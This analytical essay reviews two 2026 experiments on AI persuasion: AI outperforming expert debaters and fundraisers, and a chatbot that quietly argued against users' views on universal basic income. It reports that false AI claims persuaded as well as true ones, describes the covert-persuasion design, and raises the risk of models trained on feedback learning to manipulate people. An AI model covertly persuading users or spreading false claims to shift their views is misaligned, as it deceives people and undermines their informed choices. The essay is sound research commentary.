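*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, a participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated her agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something nonpolitical.

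One group of persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but the AI did no better than the debaters when it had to write messages as short and as slowly as theirs.

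This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, and across groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much people's views changed. A natural reading is that people acquired new beliefs about the policies. If so, the change would meet an informed-preference standard only where the claims were true. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

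The policy ratings can't confirm that reading. Suppose a voter values each percentage point by which a policy reduces poverty at 2, and expects the policy to cost her 12. If she thinks it would reduce poverty by 5 points, she opposes it, because 2 × 5 − 12 is −2. A chatbot could convince her that the reduction would be 7 points, or it could bring her to value each point at 2.8. Either way, the policy is now worth 2 to her, and if a survey records only whether she supports it, her answer will change in the same way.

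Researchers could distinguish a change in her beliefs from a change in her values by also asking, before and after the conversation, about a policy with stated effects. If only her beliefs had changed, she would still reject a policy that was certain to reduce poverty by 5 points at a cost of 12, whereas she would accept it if she had come to value the reduction more. She might value it more because her beliefs about its further effects had changed, so researchers would also need to ask why it mattered to her. As another check, they could tell participants afterwards which of the chatbot's claims were false, since attitudes that rested on those claims should move back.

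In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Giving away real money is stronger evidence than agreeing on a survey, but it doesn't show that people cared more about children than before. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what donations achieve, so people may have decided that their money would do more good. Participants also rated the AI higher than the fundraisers for arousing emotion, which might have kept the children's needs on their minds for a few minutes.

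The effects mostly faded. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. People may have forgotten the claims, or the issue may have stopped being salient. A lasting change in what they valued would probably have produced larger effects at follow-up, though a small change in a few people could easily have gone unnoticed.

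These participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines a chatbot's attempts to persuade people during ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

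| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Median number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert version had few opportunities to persuade people. It mentioned basic income to only 60% of its users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make the subject more likely to come up. But the lack of opportunities explains only part of the gap. Among users the chatbot did argue with, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

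Velez and colleagues measured attitudes with three questions. Two asked whether people supported a basic income, and that support depends heavily on what they think it would do. The third asked whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which is closer to a question about values. Even that answer could rest on beliefs, such as whether people would stop working. The three-question scale therefore can't show whether the open conversation changed what people believed, what they cared about or what they were thinking about when they answered.

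Both experiments tested AI systems that researchers had instructed to persuade. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the danger is that a system trained on people's reactions learns to influence them to get higher ratings. Velez and colleagues changed only their chatbot's instructions, and they note that further training can make a model more persuasive. Their result therefore offers some reassurance about a company quietly rewriting a chatbot's instructions, but much less about a system that has learned from millions of users which remarks make them easier to please. To test the effect of such training, researchers could randomly assign people to use a system with or without it for several months. Before and after, they could ask people which outcomes they prefer when all the consequences are stated, and which preferences they would like to have a year from now.
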